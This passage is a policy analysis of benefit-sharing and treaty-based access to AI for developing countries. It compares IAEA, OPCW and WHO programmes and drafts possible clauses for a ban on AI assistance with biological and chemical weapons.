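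Letting public bodies decide instead of companies would not solve the problem either. One of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that scientists abroad might hesitate to use a platform run by the US government. Another said that some researchers might be afraid to give their names because they could lose funding because of their research interests. A regional or international host might win more trust, but it would need a company's permission to offer the company's best models.

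Access would also depend on the company's government. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, whether or not they had been vetted. A laboratory that had passed every check would have lost Fable 5 that day, and an appeal to Anthropic could not have restored it. A downloaded model would have kept working, which is a reason for a public laboratory to want its own copy, even if the checks for getting one are stricter.

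## What have earlier benefit-sharing bargains delivered, and what is proposed for AI?

A laboratory with trusted access can lose it if a company or its government changes its mind. Benefit-sharing could be more durable. It is an obligation or programme that gives countries without a technology part of its gains, such as access, money or training. Governments have arranged it for nuclear technology and chemistry and are still negotiating it for dangerous viruses.

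### Nuclear assistance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), best known for its inspections, also runs a technical cooperation programme that provides equipment, experts and training. The IAEA told its members that in 2024 the programme supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed, and 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits. Health and nutrition was the largest area of work, followed by food and farming. Little of the work involves power stations. A typical project might help a hospital start radiotherapy or teach hydrologists to trace groundwater using the isotopes in it.

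Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. Each year members agree on a target and the IAEA suggests a share for each country, but nobody has to pay. Donors can also give extra-budgetary money, which comes on top of the fund. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) gives ten years of figures:

| | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the fund | €69.8 million | €96.0 million |
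| Paid by members | €65.6 million | €91.2 million |
| Share of target paid | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Extra-budgetary money | €11.9 million | €34.1 million |
| Total, including smaller items | €78.9 million | €135.4 million |

Payments never fell below 92% of the target in those ten years, which is a good record for a voluntary fund. But the fund depends on a few large payers. In 2024, the United States and China together supplied about 41% of payments. Of the 177 members, 111 paid their full share or more, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. Most of the 50 were small or poor countries whose shares were low, but Spain, with a share of nearly €2 million, also paid nothing. Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each paid more than five times their share.

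IAEA members set a target of €98 million in voluntary contributions for 2025, according to the agency's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024). They paid 99.6% of it. The EU complained that unpaid compulsory dues to the agency's regular budget had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessment. Some of that debt may have been older, so the comparison isn't exact. But it should make us less confident that compulsory dues would secure a fund, whether for AI or for the cooperation projects in the draft BWC report.

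Developing countries are still dissatisfied. In a statement to the IAEA's board in June, G-77 and China (2026) said that the programme's resources were not "sufficient, assured and predictable". Total new resources and extra-budgetary money both fell in 2025, even though the fund nearly met its target. The group also objected to the programme's growing reliance on extra-budgetary money, which rose from 15% of the total in 2015 to 25% in 2024. Donors can stop giving this money at any time and often choose what it pays for.

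Donors and recipients also disagree about who should benefit. Australia, which gave about €1.2 million in extra-budgetary money and other support in 2025, wants the programme to help mainly the countries with the greatest development needs, according to *Strengthening of the Agency’s technical cooperation activities* (2026) by its Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna. The G-77 and China reject any conditions, including a requirement that a country first improve its nuclear security.

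The G-77 and China also complain that equipment is delayed or denied, and that trainees and experts from developing countries face visa restrictions. So a project can have the IAEA's approval and funding and still have to wait for an exporting government to issue a licence. An AI fund could face the same problem if it bought computing hardware for countries under US export controls.

The sums are modest. Divided evenly, the 2024 total would have been about €900,000 for each country or territory, which could make a real difference to a cancer ward but would not close a national gap in technology.

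### What India did with a peaceful reactor

CIRUS, the Canadian reactor behind India's 1974 nuclear test, began operating in 1960 under an agreement with minimal safeguards. The United States had agreed in 1956 to supply heavy water, which the reactor needed. According to *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a declassified American cable by Schneider, India promised to use the heavy water for research into atomic energy and its use "for peaceful purposes".

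India took that phrase to include peaceful explosions. Canadian officials discovered in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not consider any explosive use of CIRUS plutonium peaceful. India tested its device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful.

The suppliers had obtained a promise of peaceful use without agreeing on what counted as peaceful. The reactor had been running for a decade by the time the US government stated its own interpretation. A developer that gives away a full copy of an AI model is in a similar position, because it cannot get the copy back by objecting later. The episode is also relevant to this year's BWC talks, where Cuba won a reference to "peaceful purposes" but nobody said who would define them.

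CIRUS came from a deal between governments, not from the IAEA. The main evidence on the IAEA's own programme is a statistical study of projects since 1972 by Brown and Kaplow, *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They think such help makes a weapons programme cheaper. But a government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for this help, so the help may be a result of its interest in weapons as much as a cause.

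Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often instead hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Brown and Kaplow's result concerns one part of the programme, while Hymans writes about civil cooperation in general. Most of the IAEA's help is less sensitive. Its largest areas of spending in 2025 were health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security, according to the EU (2026), whose members and Commission contributed more than €26 million that year.

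### Chemistry at the OPCW

Under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW mostly provides know-how. Its Associate Programme gives chemists and engineers from developing countries several weeks of courses and a placement in industry. Other schemes support research projects and provide training in laboratory analysis. The OPCW also runs a cooperation programme for Africa, now in its seventh phase, and a Centre for Chemistry and Technology in the Netherlands, which opened in 2023.

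The main complaint about money at the OPCW differs from the one at the IAEA. The Non-Aligned Movement and China's *Statement on behalf of the members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2025) expresses deep concern that the OPCW moved "considerable amounts" out of its cooperation programme between 2018 and 2024. The statement gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much developing countries lost. It asks the OPCW to carry out projects promptly and keep unspent cooperation money in a special fund, which suggests that some of the money was moved because staff had not managed to spend it. One reason may be that the pandemic stopped most travel for training during part of that period.

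Cooperation at the OPCW draws on the regular budget, which members must fund, while the IAEA has a voluntary fund reserved for technical cooperation. A compulsory budget doesn't protect cooperation if managers can move the money elsewhere, so a separate fund may protect it better. The NAM and China want both the special fund and money from the regular budget for future phases of the Africa programme.

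### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's (WHO's) laboratories. Companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia expected it could not afford or obtain. In 2011 WHO members agreed that companies using the WHO's network of flu laboratories would contribute to the network's costs and to countries' preparations, and that manufacturers would promise the WHO a share of their products in a pandemic. The companies have paid tens of millions of dollars a year. The promise about products is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009.

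The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend this idea to other pathogens. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding treaty, according to the WHO. The exchange would work roughly like this:

1. A country that finds a dangerous new pathogen quickly shares samples and genetic sequences.
2. Manufacturers that take part in the system use them to develop vaccines, treatments and tests.
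3. In a pandemic, each of these manufacturers aims to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of what it produces, at least half of that as a donation.
4. The WHO distributes the products according to need.

Countries can't use any of this yet, because the agreement cannot take effect until they agree on the annex that contains its detailed rules. Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the talks in September wanted standard contracts to bind manufacturers. Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, said that "goodwill assistance" could not replace the link between sharing samples and receiving products. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that it was normal to want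 to know what each side had committed to.

The African countries want to go further and keep pathogen samples and data under national or regional control. A manufacturer would have to accept the terms of the country or regional body and sign a contract with the WHO before getting access. That would give African governments much more bargaining power, but it might also cause delays in an outbreak, when a few days can matter.

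Other provisions were unsettled after the September session, including which laboratories and databases would take part and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Negotiators met again in November and are now aiming for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

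Developing countries have some leverage in these talks because manufacturers want the samples and genetic sequences they hold, though it may be less than they would like. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports Pakistan's answer to the argument that companies can get sequences anyway. Pakistan said that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. That difference matters to a company that worries about lawsuits or wants the earliest samples, but it may not persuade one that can already download the sequence it needs.

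### What is on offer for AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues for the research organisation GovAI, is the main academic study of the subject. It distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. A free subscription can let a hospital start reading scans within a week, while having its own computing centre lets a country decide which diseases to work on. Cash is the most flexible, but only if exporters are willing to sell what the recipient wants to buy.

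Governments have announced several programmes since 2024, none of them legally binding:

| Offer | What it transfers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI, proposed | Skills, data and affordable computing power | Voluntary donors |
| China's capacity-building action plan, 2024 | Training, workshops and joint projects | Mainly China |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | Model access, computing credits and training | Eight American companies and the US government |
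| American AI exports programme, 2025 | Packages of chips, models and software | Buyers, with some US financing |
| Current AI, launched at the 2025 Paris summit | Open data and tools for public use | France, foundations and companies |

The UN's plan is the most ambitious. In February 2026 Guterres gave the fund a target of $3 billion, roughly 20 times what the IAEA's programme had in 2024. Reaching it depends on voluntary pledges, because the UN can't require anyone to contribute. The IAEA, which usually comes close to its targets, suggests a share for each country and publishes a list of who has paid. An AI fund could copy both practices at little cost, but it would still need a few rich countries or companies to provide most of the money.

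China promised ten workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025, and had begun to hold them by 2024. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The number of workshops held is a poor measure of what participants could do afterwards, and workshops don't provide laboratories with computing time.

The American offer has changed with the government. In 2024 the State Department and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced commitments of more than $100 million. That figure may overstate what the companies give up, because they can value computing credits at list price. In 2025 a new administration dismantled the main US aid agency and ordered a programme to sell American AI abroad as a complete package. Countries that can afford the package may find it useful, but selling it to them is not benefit-sharing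 in the ordinary sense.

Current AI started with about $400 million in commitments. That figure, like the American one from 2024, is money promised. Judging any of these programmes by results would require knowing how many laboratories or clinics received something, whether they were still using it a year later, and what they would have had otherwise. The IAEA at least publishes its projects, spending and fellowships by country.

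The release of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, may be the largest transfer of AI so far, though nobody designed it as aid. The companies have no obligation to release models and could stop, but recipients need no contract and can keep the copies they have.

Researchers have made more ambitious proposals for countries to develop AI together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a treaty organisation that would develop advanced AI and distribute the benefits to all its members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to bring the technology to countries that private companies serve badly. It cites the example of bulk vaccine contracts that international bodies have negotiated for low-income countries. Governments have created neither organisation, and the two leading AI powers show little sign of wanting to pool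 their best work.

Of these ideas, a bulk contract looks the easiest to carry out. A health fund could buy several years of model access for public laboratories in 50 countries, with fixed prices and notice before any suspension. The company would not have to move its models, and the contract would suit a company that wants customers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional safety treaty, reports that Dennis and colleagues think benefit-sharing may appeal to leading countries for that reason.

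Money alone would not ensure that help reached the right place. In the collection by Revill and Garzón Maceda, Einas Mohammed, a UN official who previously worked for the African Union, blames past failures of cooperation on governments' difficulty in identifying gaps, competing national priorities and poor matchmaking. An AI fund that began by asking companies what they had to spare would probably match help to needs just as poorly.

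### Can benefits buy consent to a ban?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* treats benefit-sharing partly as an incentive for countries that are not at the forefront of AI to sign. Suppose a ban would bring a country security gains worth $4 million a year but cost its scientists $10 million in lost AI help. The country would refuse to sign, unless signing also brought it something like $8 million in computing and training.

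This works only if the country must sign to get the $8 million. If the money comes either way, it makes the country better off but gives it no reason to sign. An inducement therefore has to withhold something from countries that do not sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. That arrangement resembles the technology denial that critics already object to.

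The evidence from the weapons treaties is mixed. Brown and Kaplow describe nuclear assistance as part of the central bargain of non-proliferation, and nearly every country has joined the NPT. But assistance can hardly have been decisive, since a country can belong to the IAEA and its cooperation programme without joining the NPT. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, both paid their full shares into the cooperation fund in 2024. North Korea received IAEA assistance, for which it still owes $39,712, but left the agency in 1994 and later tested nuclear weapons.

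The BWC supports the same conclusion. Nearly every country has joined it, although its assistance database seems to have produced few partnerships, if any. Most governments apparently didn't need benefits in return for giving up weapons they had never wanted. A simple ban on AI help with such weapons might win similar support without offering any.

Benefits seem to matter more to governments when they are asked to take on new burdens. In Geneva, developing countries have tied their support for stronger BWC measures to the cooperation mechanism, and the Pandemic Agreement is stuck because they want the terms for sharing products settled along with those for sharing samples. A ban on AI weapons assistance could also burden governments. They might have to police companies that host open-weight models, require DNA suppliers to screen orders, or accept that their own scientists will have more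 requests refused. A ministry with a few specialists could sign such a rule but would need money and training to carry it out.

The form of a ban also affects whose consent it needs. China and the United States have most of the leading models, and a training fund would be no incentive to either. Poorer countries have few models to restrain, so a ban could reduce much of the risk without their signatures, at least at first. They have more power in a body that works by consensus, such as the BWC working group. But once governments see that holding out is rewarded, more of them will do it.

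### A payment or a right

Many NAM countries would object to being offered AI access in return for signing a new agreement. They see Article X as a bargain and think they have already kept their side of it, so they would regard that access as something they are already owed.

Developing countries take the same view in other forums. The NAM and China call Article XI "one of the core objectives" of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The G-77 and China say technical cooperation should not be subject to "any form of conditionality". In the pandemic talks, Indonesia said no country wants its response to depend on "charity". A right without an enforceable contract can come to resemble charity.

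If benefits are given in exchange for restraint, a country that stays out gets nothing, the amount is negotiable, and donors can stop providing them when a country breaks the rule. If benefits are a right, donors owe them to every member in good standing and are in breach if they fail to provide them. An exchange also tends to favour whichever countries could cause the most trouble, which would be hard to reconcile with Australia's wish to help the neediest first, or with most people's sense of fairness.

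Article X specifies little, which weakens the claim of right. A member could accept that it owes cooperation in biology and still deny that it owes anyone a subscription to GPT-Rosalind. The claim also can't cover every new burden. If a ban requires a country to set up an inspection office, paying for that office is ordinary compensation rather than a benefit already promised under Article X.

Supporters of a ban could therefore treat existing access to peaceful science as something the ban must not reduce, whether or not a country signs, and separately offer new money for carrying it out. Protecting existing access would respect the NAM's reading without requiring donors to endorse it, and the new money could depend on signing without seeming to withhold existing access as pressure to sign. Some NAM governments would still say that the cooperation they are owed is decades overdue, and a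 training budget for AI inspectors would not resolve that complaint.

### Benefits that carry less risk

Sharing a technology can give the recipient the means to misuse it, as happened with CIRUS. *MAGIC* proposes broad international participation but acknowledges that fear of misuse may require the consortium to be more selective about who takes part. If security checks fell mostly on applicants from poorer countries, the consortium would reproduce the exclusion it was meant to remedy.

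The conflict is much sharper for some benefits than for others:

| Benefit | Main route to misuse | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance and diagnostic tools | Little, apart from sensitive data on new pathogens | Partly |
| Training in biosafety and data analysis | General skills that a few people might abuse | No |
| Screened models on the provider's computers | Requests that get past the filter | Yes |
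| Computing power | Running or retraining open-weight models without safeguards | Yes, if the computers are elsewhere |
| Full copies of powerful biological models | Design work that nobody else can see | No |

The first two would help most countries even if no attack ever happened. A tool that helps a central African clinic recognise Ebola a few days sooner saves lives without teaching anyone to make a virus. It also makes an attack less damaging, which gives donors concerned mainly with security a reason to fund it. The IAEA's programme already tends to favour this kind of work, in hospitals and on farms.

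Most of the remaining options involve screened tools. A company could give public laboratories abroad a model that helps design diagnostic tests, and handle the riskiest requests through separate trusted-access checks. But as the June withdrawal showed, the same control that lets the provider cut off an attacker also lets the provider, or its government, cut off everyone else. A multi-year contract with a notice period would help in a commercial dispute, but probably not against an order from the US Commerce Department.

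Developing countries may reasonably see a list of safe benefits as another way of limiting them to low-end technology. Surveillance software helps a country use other people's AI, while computing power and full copies of models would let it build its own. Much of what it might build has nothing to do with weapons. A model for Swahili or for cassava disease needs computing time but no data on dangerous viruses. Donors could supply computing time generously and be cautious only with the small group of biological models that would give an attacker real help.

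## Do the treaties protect access to AI, and how could a ban be worded to respect that?

Developing countries would not have to bargain for AI access if the weapons treaties already guaranteed it. In Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), members promise an exchange of "equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful biology, and in Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) they make a similar promise for chemistry. Neither article mentions software, and no court or treaty body has decided whether they cover AI. A lawyer would look first at the ordinary meaning of the words and the treaty's purpose, then at how members have since applied the text, and, if doubt remained, at the negotiating record.

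### Is an AI model "information"?

An AI system's answers fit the treaty wording most easily. If a virologist asks how a mutation changes the way an antibody binds, the answer is scientific information, just as it would be if a colleague had written it. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are less obviously information because nobody can read them, though the weights of a model that predicts protein shapes are surely technological. Access to a model that runs on its developer's computers is the hardest to fit, because the user never receives the model and the arrangement looks more like a service than an exchange.

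On a narrow reading, Article X of the BWC covers only things meant "for the use of" biological agents and toxins, which excludes general-purpose tools such as telephones and chatbots. In advice to BWC members, which UNIDIR published, Cassidy Nelson observed that people increasingly take "equipment" to mean physical hardware such as pipettes and sequencers. Nelson argued that members should therefore clarify that cloud computing and credits for secure access to models also count. This recommendation gives the narrow reading some indirect support, since members would hardly need to clarify the point if everyone already agreed on it.

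The best support for a broad reading comes from the exporters' own practice. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that governments' export controls cover a growing volume of biological transfers, particularly of software and technology. Exporters defend these controls under Article III of the BWC. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department even required an export licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 on Anthropic's computers. A government that calls access to a model a transfer when it wants to stop it will find it awkward to deny this when another country asks for access. (The argument isn't airtight, because a government can define exports in its own law however it likes without changing what a treaty means.)

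BWC members have also described Article X more broadly than its text does. A paper from the 2011 review conference, published by the United Nations, lists what members should not use Article III to restrict, starting with "scientific knowledge, technology". The paragraph on transfers that delegates provisionally approved in August 2026 uses the same words, according to the United Nations transcript.

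The broad reading seems more convincing for answers about biology and for models trained on biological data. It is weaker for computing time and general chatbot use, which have little connection with biological agents. The case for access is slightly stronger for chemistry, because Article XI of the CWC covers information "relating to the development and application of chemistry", a looser link than the BWC requires.

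### What governments would owe

Facilitating an exchange means making it easier, for example by granting licences promptly or paying for training. It does not require a government to hand over whatever another member requests. "Fullest possible" sets a higher standard, but the phrase has no agreed limit. Exporters tend to read "possible" as what a government judges it can do within its security policy, laws and budget. Their critics answer that only practical constraints and the ban on weapons itself should limit exchange, so a government has to justify each barrier as a way of preventing weapons.

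The United Kingdom's *What constitutes assistance and cooperation under Article X?* (2021), a paper for BWC members, accepts that nobody has a definitive answer. It urges a broad view of what counts, from disease surveillance to cleaning up contaminated soil, whether or not the work goes through the BWC. This lets donors count nearly everything they already do, but it also makes it somewhat harder for them to argue that AI tools for the same work fall outside Article X.

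The paper also traces one of the article's loopholes to August 1971, when non-aligned states proposed the duty to cooperate. The British Foreign Office called the proposal harmless in an internal note but suggested limiting the duty to members "in a position to do so", given the level of science in some of the countries likely to join. The United States also wanted wording closer to that of the nuclear treaty. On this evidence, the phrase was meant to excuse countries with little to share, and a rich government that treats it as permission to choose whether to share is stretching it. However, one official's note can't show what every delegation intended.

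These duties bind states, not companies. Amanda Moodie of the US National Defense University, writing in the collection by Revill and Garzón Maceda, points out that governments usually cannot force private firms to transfer technology. Moodie leaves open whether a firm's own cooperation counts towards its government's duty. If Anthropic blocks a question on its own initiative, the United States has not broken Article X on any likely reading.

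A legal ban would change this, because a government is responsible for a law that penalises companies for helping weapon-makers. The government would have to carry out the BWC in a manner "designed to avoid hampering" peaceful biology. On a narrow reading, "designed" refers to intention, so a neutrally worded law complies even if nervous companies block too much. A critic could reply that a government that knows its law is hampering scientists and doesn't change it can no longer claim to have designed it to avoid doing so. Richard Lennane's account of how export controls unintentionally hamper laboratories supports the critic.

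A government might also pass an AI law without mentioning the BWC and then say that the law does not implement the Convention. That argument would be harder to make about chemistry, because Article XI of the CWC bars restrictions incompatible with that treaty, whatever their stated basis.

### Four test cases

Suppose that a government requires each of these restrictions by law:

| Restriction | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
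|---|---|---|
| Refusing weapon-specific instructions to everyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Filtering a wide area of virology | Allowed | A breach if a narrower filter would do |
| Blocking a whole country | Allowed if the government cites a weapons risk | A breach without evidence of weapons work or a UN sanction |
| Omitting pathogen data from an open-weight model | Allowed | Allowed, though limits on the data itself may not be |

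Requiring AI systems to refuse requests for weapon-specific instructions raises few treaty problems. No treaty gives anyone a right to instructions for spreading anthrax over a city, and Article IV of the BWC already requires members to prevent weapons work on their territory. The only people with a plausible complaint are those who design detectors and protective equipment, since Article I allows work with biological agents for protective purposes. They seldom need such instructions, and those who do can get help through a government laboratory.

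The virology filter is much more contentious. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's first, very broad biology filter with a much narrower one after about two months. If a law had kept the original filter after that, the government would have struggled to argue that it was necessary. The government could still argue that the blocked information remains available in journals and from other models. That defence is fair for textbook facts but poor for the analysis of a laboratory's unpublished data.

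Responsibility for such a filter would depend on the law's wording. If the law listed the subjects to block, the government would plainly be responsible for the list. If it punished companies for anything that might "facilitate" a weapon, each company would decide how much to block, and the company and the government could blame each other.

The exporters have one good textual argument for blocking a whole country. The nuclear treaty protects peaceful use "without discrimination", and the drafters of Article X copied a long phrase from that treaty's peaceful-use article but left out those two words. However, Article X gives every member a right to take part in the exchange, and a complete block leaves one member with nothing. A government that suspects a weapons programme at a military institute can cite Article III against the institute and its suppliers. It would have more trouble justifying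 a block that also stops a crop scientist 500 miles away from using the model. Sanctions from the UN Security Council are different because obligations under the UN Charter override other treaties. Sanctions that one government imposes alone would remain in dispute, as they have been for decades.

Leaving pathogen data out of an open-weight model is nearly as easy to defend as refusing weapon instructions. The developer has not withheld anything that exists, and a duty to exchange information does not require anyone to create a model. Restricting the underlying data is harder to defend. Sequences and laboratory measurements are clearly scientific information, so a rule that kept foreign scientists from seeing them would need a justification under Article III. Bloomfield and colleagues would limit their controls mainly to new data on viruses, which makes such a justification easier, but other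 members might still not accept it.

No one has the authority to settle the disputed cases. Under Article V of the BWC, members promise to consult one another about problems in applying the treaty. They have called formal meetings to do so only twice, in 1997 and 2022, both times over alleged attacks or weapons work. Revill and Garzón Maceda suggest that members could set out steps and deadlines for raising refused exports under Article V. A government could raise an AI restriction in the same way without a new treaty, but members would only discuss it and could not issue a ruling.

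### Defining the forbidden help

Since the old guarantees leave so much open, scientists' access would depend heavily on the wording of the ban. The most important choice is how to define the help it forbids. An illustrative clause might read:

> Each party shall prohibit developers under its jurisdiction from knowingly or recklessly supplying an AI system that gives anyone specific and substantial help in making or using a biological or chemical weapon, beyond what that person could readily obtain elsewhere.

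The word "anyone" comes from the CWC and covers more than the BWC's promise, which applies only to help for states and international organisations. The words "specific and substantial" meet the objection that a ban would also cover ordinary biology.

If a ban compares an AI's help with what a person could obtain elsewhere, it forbids less every time somebody releases a more capable open-weight model, because more dangerous help becomes readily available. A drafter could instead measure against what was available on a fixed date, but companies would then have to keep refusing to provide information that anyone can look up. An attacker could also split a project into small questions, so that no single answer gives substantial help.

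Another approach would be to define the forbidden help by its purpose, as Article I of the BWC defines weapons. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, conclude that the treaty's broad, intent-based definition can adapt to future technology because it does not depend on a list that goes out of date. This is useful for governments and courts, which can investigate what somebody meant to do. But a company filtering requests has only the request itself to judge by. If the law gives it nothing but a test of intent, it has to guess, and it will probably err towards refusing.

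The CWC combines the two approaches. It defines chemical weapons by purpose, while its schedules list particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. An AI agreement could likewise make punishment depend on intent and use a short annex to list the subjects that public systems must refuse. Scientists could check a published annex to see which subjects were restricted, but attackers could also use it to learn which subjects governments considered most useful for an attack, so its entries would have to be fairly general.

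### A clause that protects peaceful use

The draft clause on forbidden help would still not stop a government from citing the ban when it wanted to restrict something else. A saving clause, which states what an agreement does not affect, could address that:

> Nothing in this agreement affects the right of any party to develop, obtain and use AI for peaceful purposes. Parties shall carry out this agreement so as to avoid hampering peaceful research or development in any country.

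All three weapons treaties offer models for this, as does the language that BWC delegates provisionally approved in August 2026.

A government can call its project peaceful and cite the peaceful-use clause when a supplier becomes suspicious, a loophole familiar from India's use of the CIRUS reactor. An AI agreement would therefore need the nuclear treaty's condition that a country claiming the right to peaceful use must keep its other promises under the treaty. But if a supplier alone decides whether a country has met that condition, it can withhold most of what the right guarantees.

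A drafter could add an exemption copied from the Australia Group, whose controls on technology leave out information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The exemption would give universities a clearer rule than the word "peaceful" does. But it could also let a developer escape the ban by putting a dangerous model's weights online, since they would then arguably be in the public domain. The exemption would therefore have to cover papers and teaching without automatically covering models.

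Cuba's amendment in August replaced "purposes not prohibited" with "peaceful purposes". An AI developer could get quite different results from the two phrases, especially if "purposes not prohibited" kept its CWC meaning:

| Request to an AI system | "Peaceful purposes" | "Purposes not prohibited" |
|---|---|---|
| A university wants help with a vaccine | Protected | Protected |
| An army wants a better gas mask | Probably protected | Protected |
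| A police force asks how tear gas spreads in a street | Arguable | Protected |
| An air force asks about a toxic rocket fuel | Probably not protected | Protected |
| A vaccine laboratory wants to make a virus spread more easily, as a test | Protected, if the developer believes the laboratory | Not protected, if the ban forbids that help whatever the purpose |

In the first four rows, "purposes not prohibited" protects at least as much as "peaceful purposes", because the CWC allows some military and police work that few people would call peaceful. In the last row, it protects less. The CWC mostly forbids purposes, so a chemist with a peaceful aim stays within the rules. An AI ban might instead forbid certain kinds of help, and "purposes not prohibited" would then protect only what the ban did not forbid.

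The wording "peaceful purposes" would also require the developer to judge a user's motives. A cautious company might accept every university and reject anyone with a military address, which would hurt a country whose best virology laboratory belongs to an army hospital. "Purposes not prohibited" would let the company check the request against the ban instead. A drafter could also keep Cuba's phrase and add a list, such as "peaceful purposes, including medicine, farming, industry and protection against weapons". That list would cover gas masks but leave the status of tear gas unresolved.

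### Equal treatment and reasons for refusal

A saving clause would do little for a scientist whose whole country is blocked. A separate clause might read:

> No party shall require or encourage a developer to refuse a user only because of nationality or location, unless the refusal follows from a Security Council decision or from specific evidence of weapons work.

The obvious model for a ban's wording is the phrase "without discrimination" in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India similarly asked during the August talks that any verification measures apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all members, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

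Governments could get around the clause with neutral criteria, such as a required biosafety committee, that exclude more laboratories in some countries than in others. If the clause also covered unequal effects, almost any check would violate it. The word "only" also leaves a gap, because a government can nearly always find a second reason. The United States would be unlikely to accept the clause without an exception for its own sanctions, and that exception would make the clause much less valuable to Cuba or Iran.

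Scientists would gain more, in practice, from a right to learn why a company had turned them down:

> A developer that refuses an application for verified access shall state the type of reason within 30 days and offer a review by someone who did not make the decision. The applicant's government may request consultations about a pattern of refusals.

This answers the complaint that a buyer cannot contest or correct an unexplained refusal. The second sentence is modelled on Article V of the BWC. Revill and Garzón Maceda expect that a body with power to settle such disputes would be more than many members would accept, so consultation is probably the most that exporters would agree to.

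The clause covers applications, not individual questions, because a company that blocks thousands of prompts an hour can't hear an appeal on each one. Governments could instead require companies to report yearly how many questions they block from each country. Moodie suggests that governments do something similar for exports by including licence refusals in their reports on Article X. A company might still evade the clause by sending a scientist's questions to an older model, or by leaving an application pending for a year, and claiming that it had refused nothing. The clause would need to count a long delay in answering an application as a refusal.

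### Review and cooperation

Any list of forbidden subjects will age quickly. Nelson points out that developers update AI models within weeks, while diplomatic cycles take years. A review clause could make the list temporary:

> The parties shall review the annex every year, with advice from independent scientists from all regions. An entry lapses after two years unless the parties renew it.

BWC members hold a review conference only about every five years, and the BWC Working Group's 2025 draft would put the information that members exchange about their laboratories and outbreaks on the same cycle. Yearly review would answer the objection that scientists will be stuck with a filter long after it has stopped being useful.

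The effect of the review would depend on what happens when the parties can't agree. Under a consensus rule, one government could end a restriction if entries expired unless renewed, or keep a pointless one in place if entries stayed until removed. A drafter could reduce both risks by making the core ban permanent and letting a large majority decide on the annex. The CWC has a quicker procedure for technical changes to its annexes, which lets a change take effect without a full amendment if no member objects in time.

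Finally, an agreement could include a duty to help:

> Parties in a position to do so shall help others carry out this agreement, and shall support public laboratories' access to AI tools and computing time for preventing, detecting and treating disease.

The wording follows Article X and addresses the objection that a ban takes something from scientists and gives nothing back. Nelson's proposal to count cloud computing and access credits as equipment would make the wording more specific. Smith and colleagues also recommend treating digital capacity as part of Article X cooperation, though they mostly mean tools for overseeing laboratories and exports.

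A donor could meet this duty while giving little, by relabelling a company's free trial as assistance or by deciding that it was not in a position to do more. A minimum contribution would prevent that, but fewer states would sign. A government that had received little help could also use that as an excuse for not enforcing the ban. The landmine treaties avoid part of the problem because, as Moodie notes, their assistance goes towards carrying out the treaty itself. An AI agreement could fund inspectors and safety testers in the same way, but many developing countries would say that this helps them with a burden without giving them access to science.

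Governments would find the saving clause and the duty to help much easier to accept, because both follow language that nearly every country has already agreed to. The clauses on equal treatment and refusals would be harder to accept because they would limit a government's control over its exports, an issue that the BWC protocol talks never resolved.

### Is any such agreement realistic?

James Lewis considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". In his August 2026 article for CEPA, he sets three conditions for success. Governments must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must agree that they need to deal with it together, and they must keep the number of negotiators small. Lewis finds Russia's thinking unclear. He says China worries about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the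 risk without pausing development. He suspects that China might join talks mainly to slow the United States down, because in earlier conventional arms negotiations it proposed limits on American weapons but not its own.

Lewis doubts that the danger is so pressing, because biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, a deterrent that remains even if AI makes them easier to design. This is a good argument about armies, but it is weaker for a small group that does not care who survives, and a ban on AI help is aimed largely at such groups.

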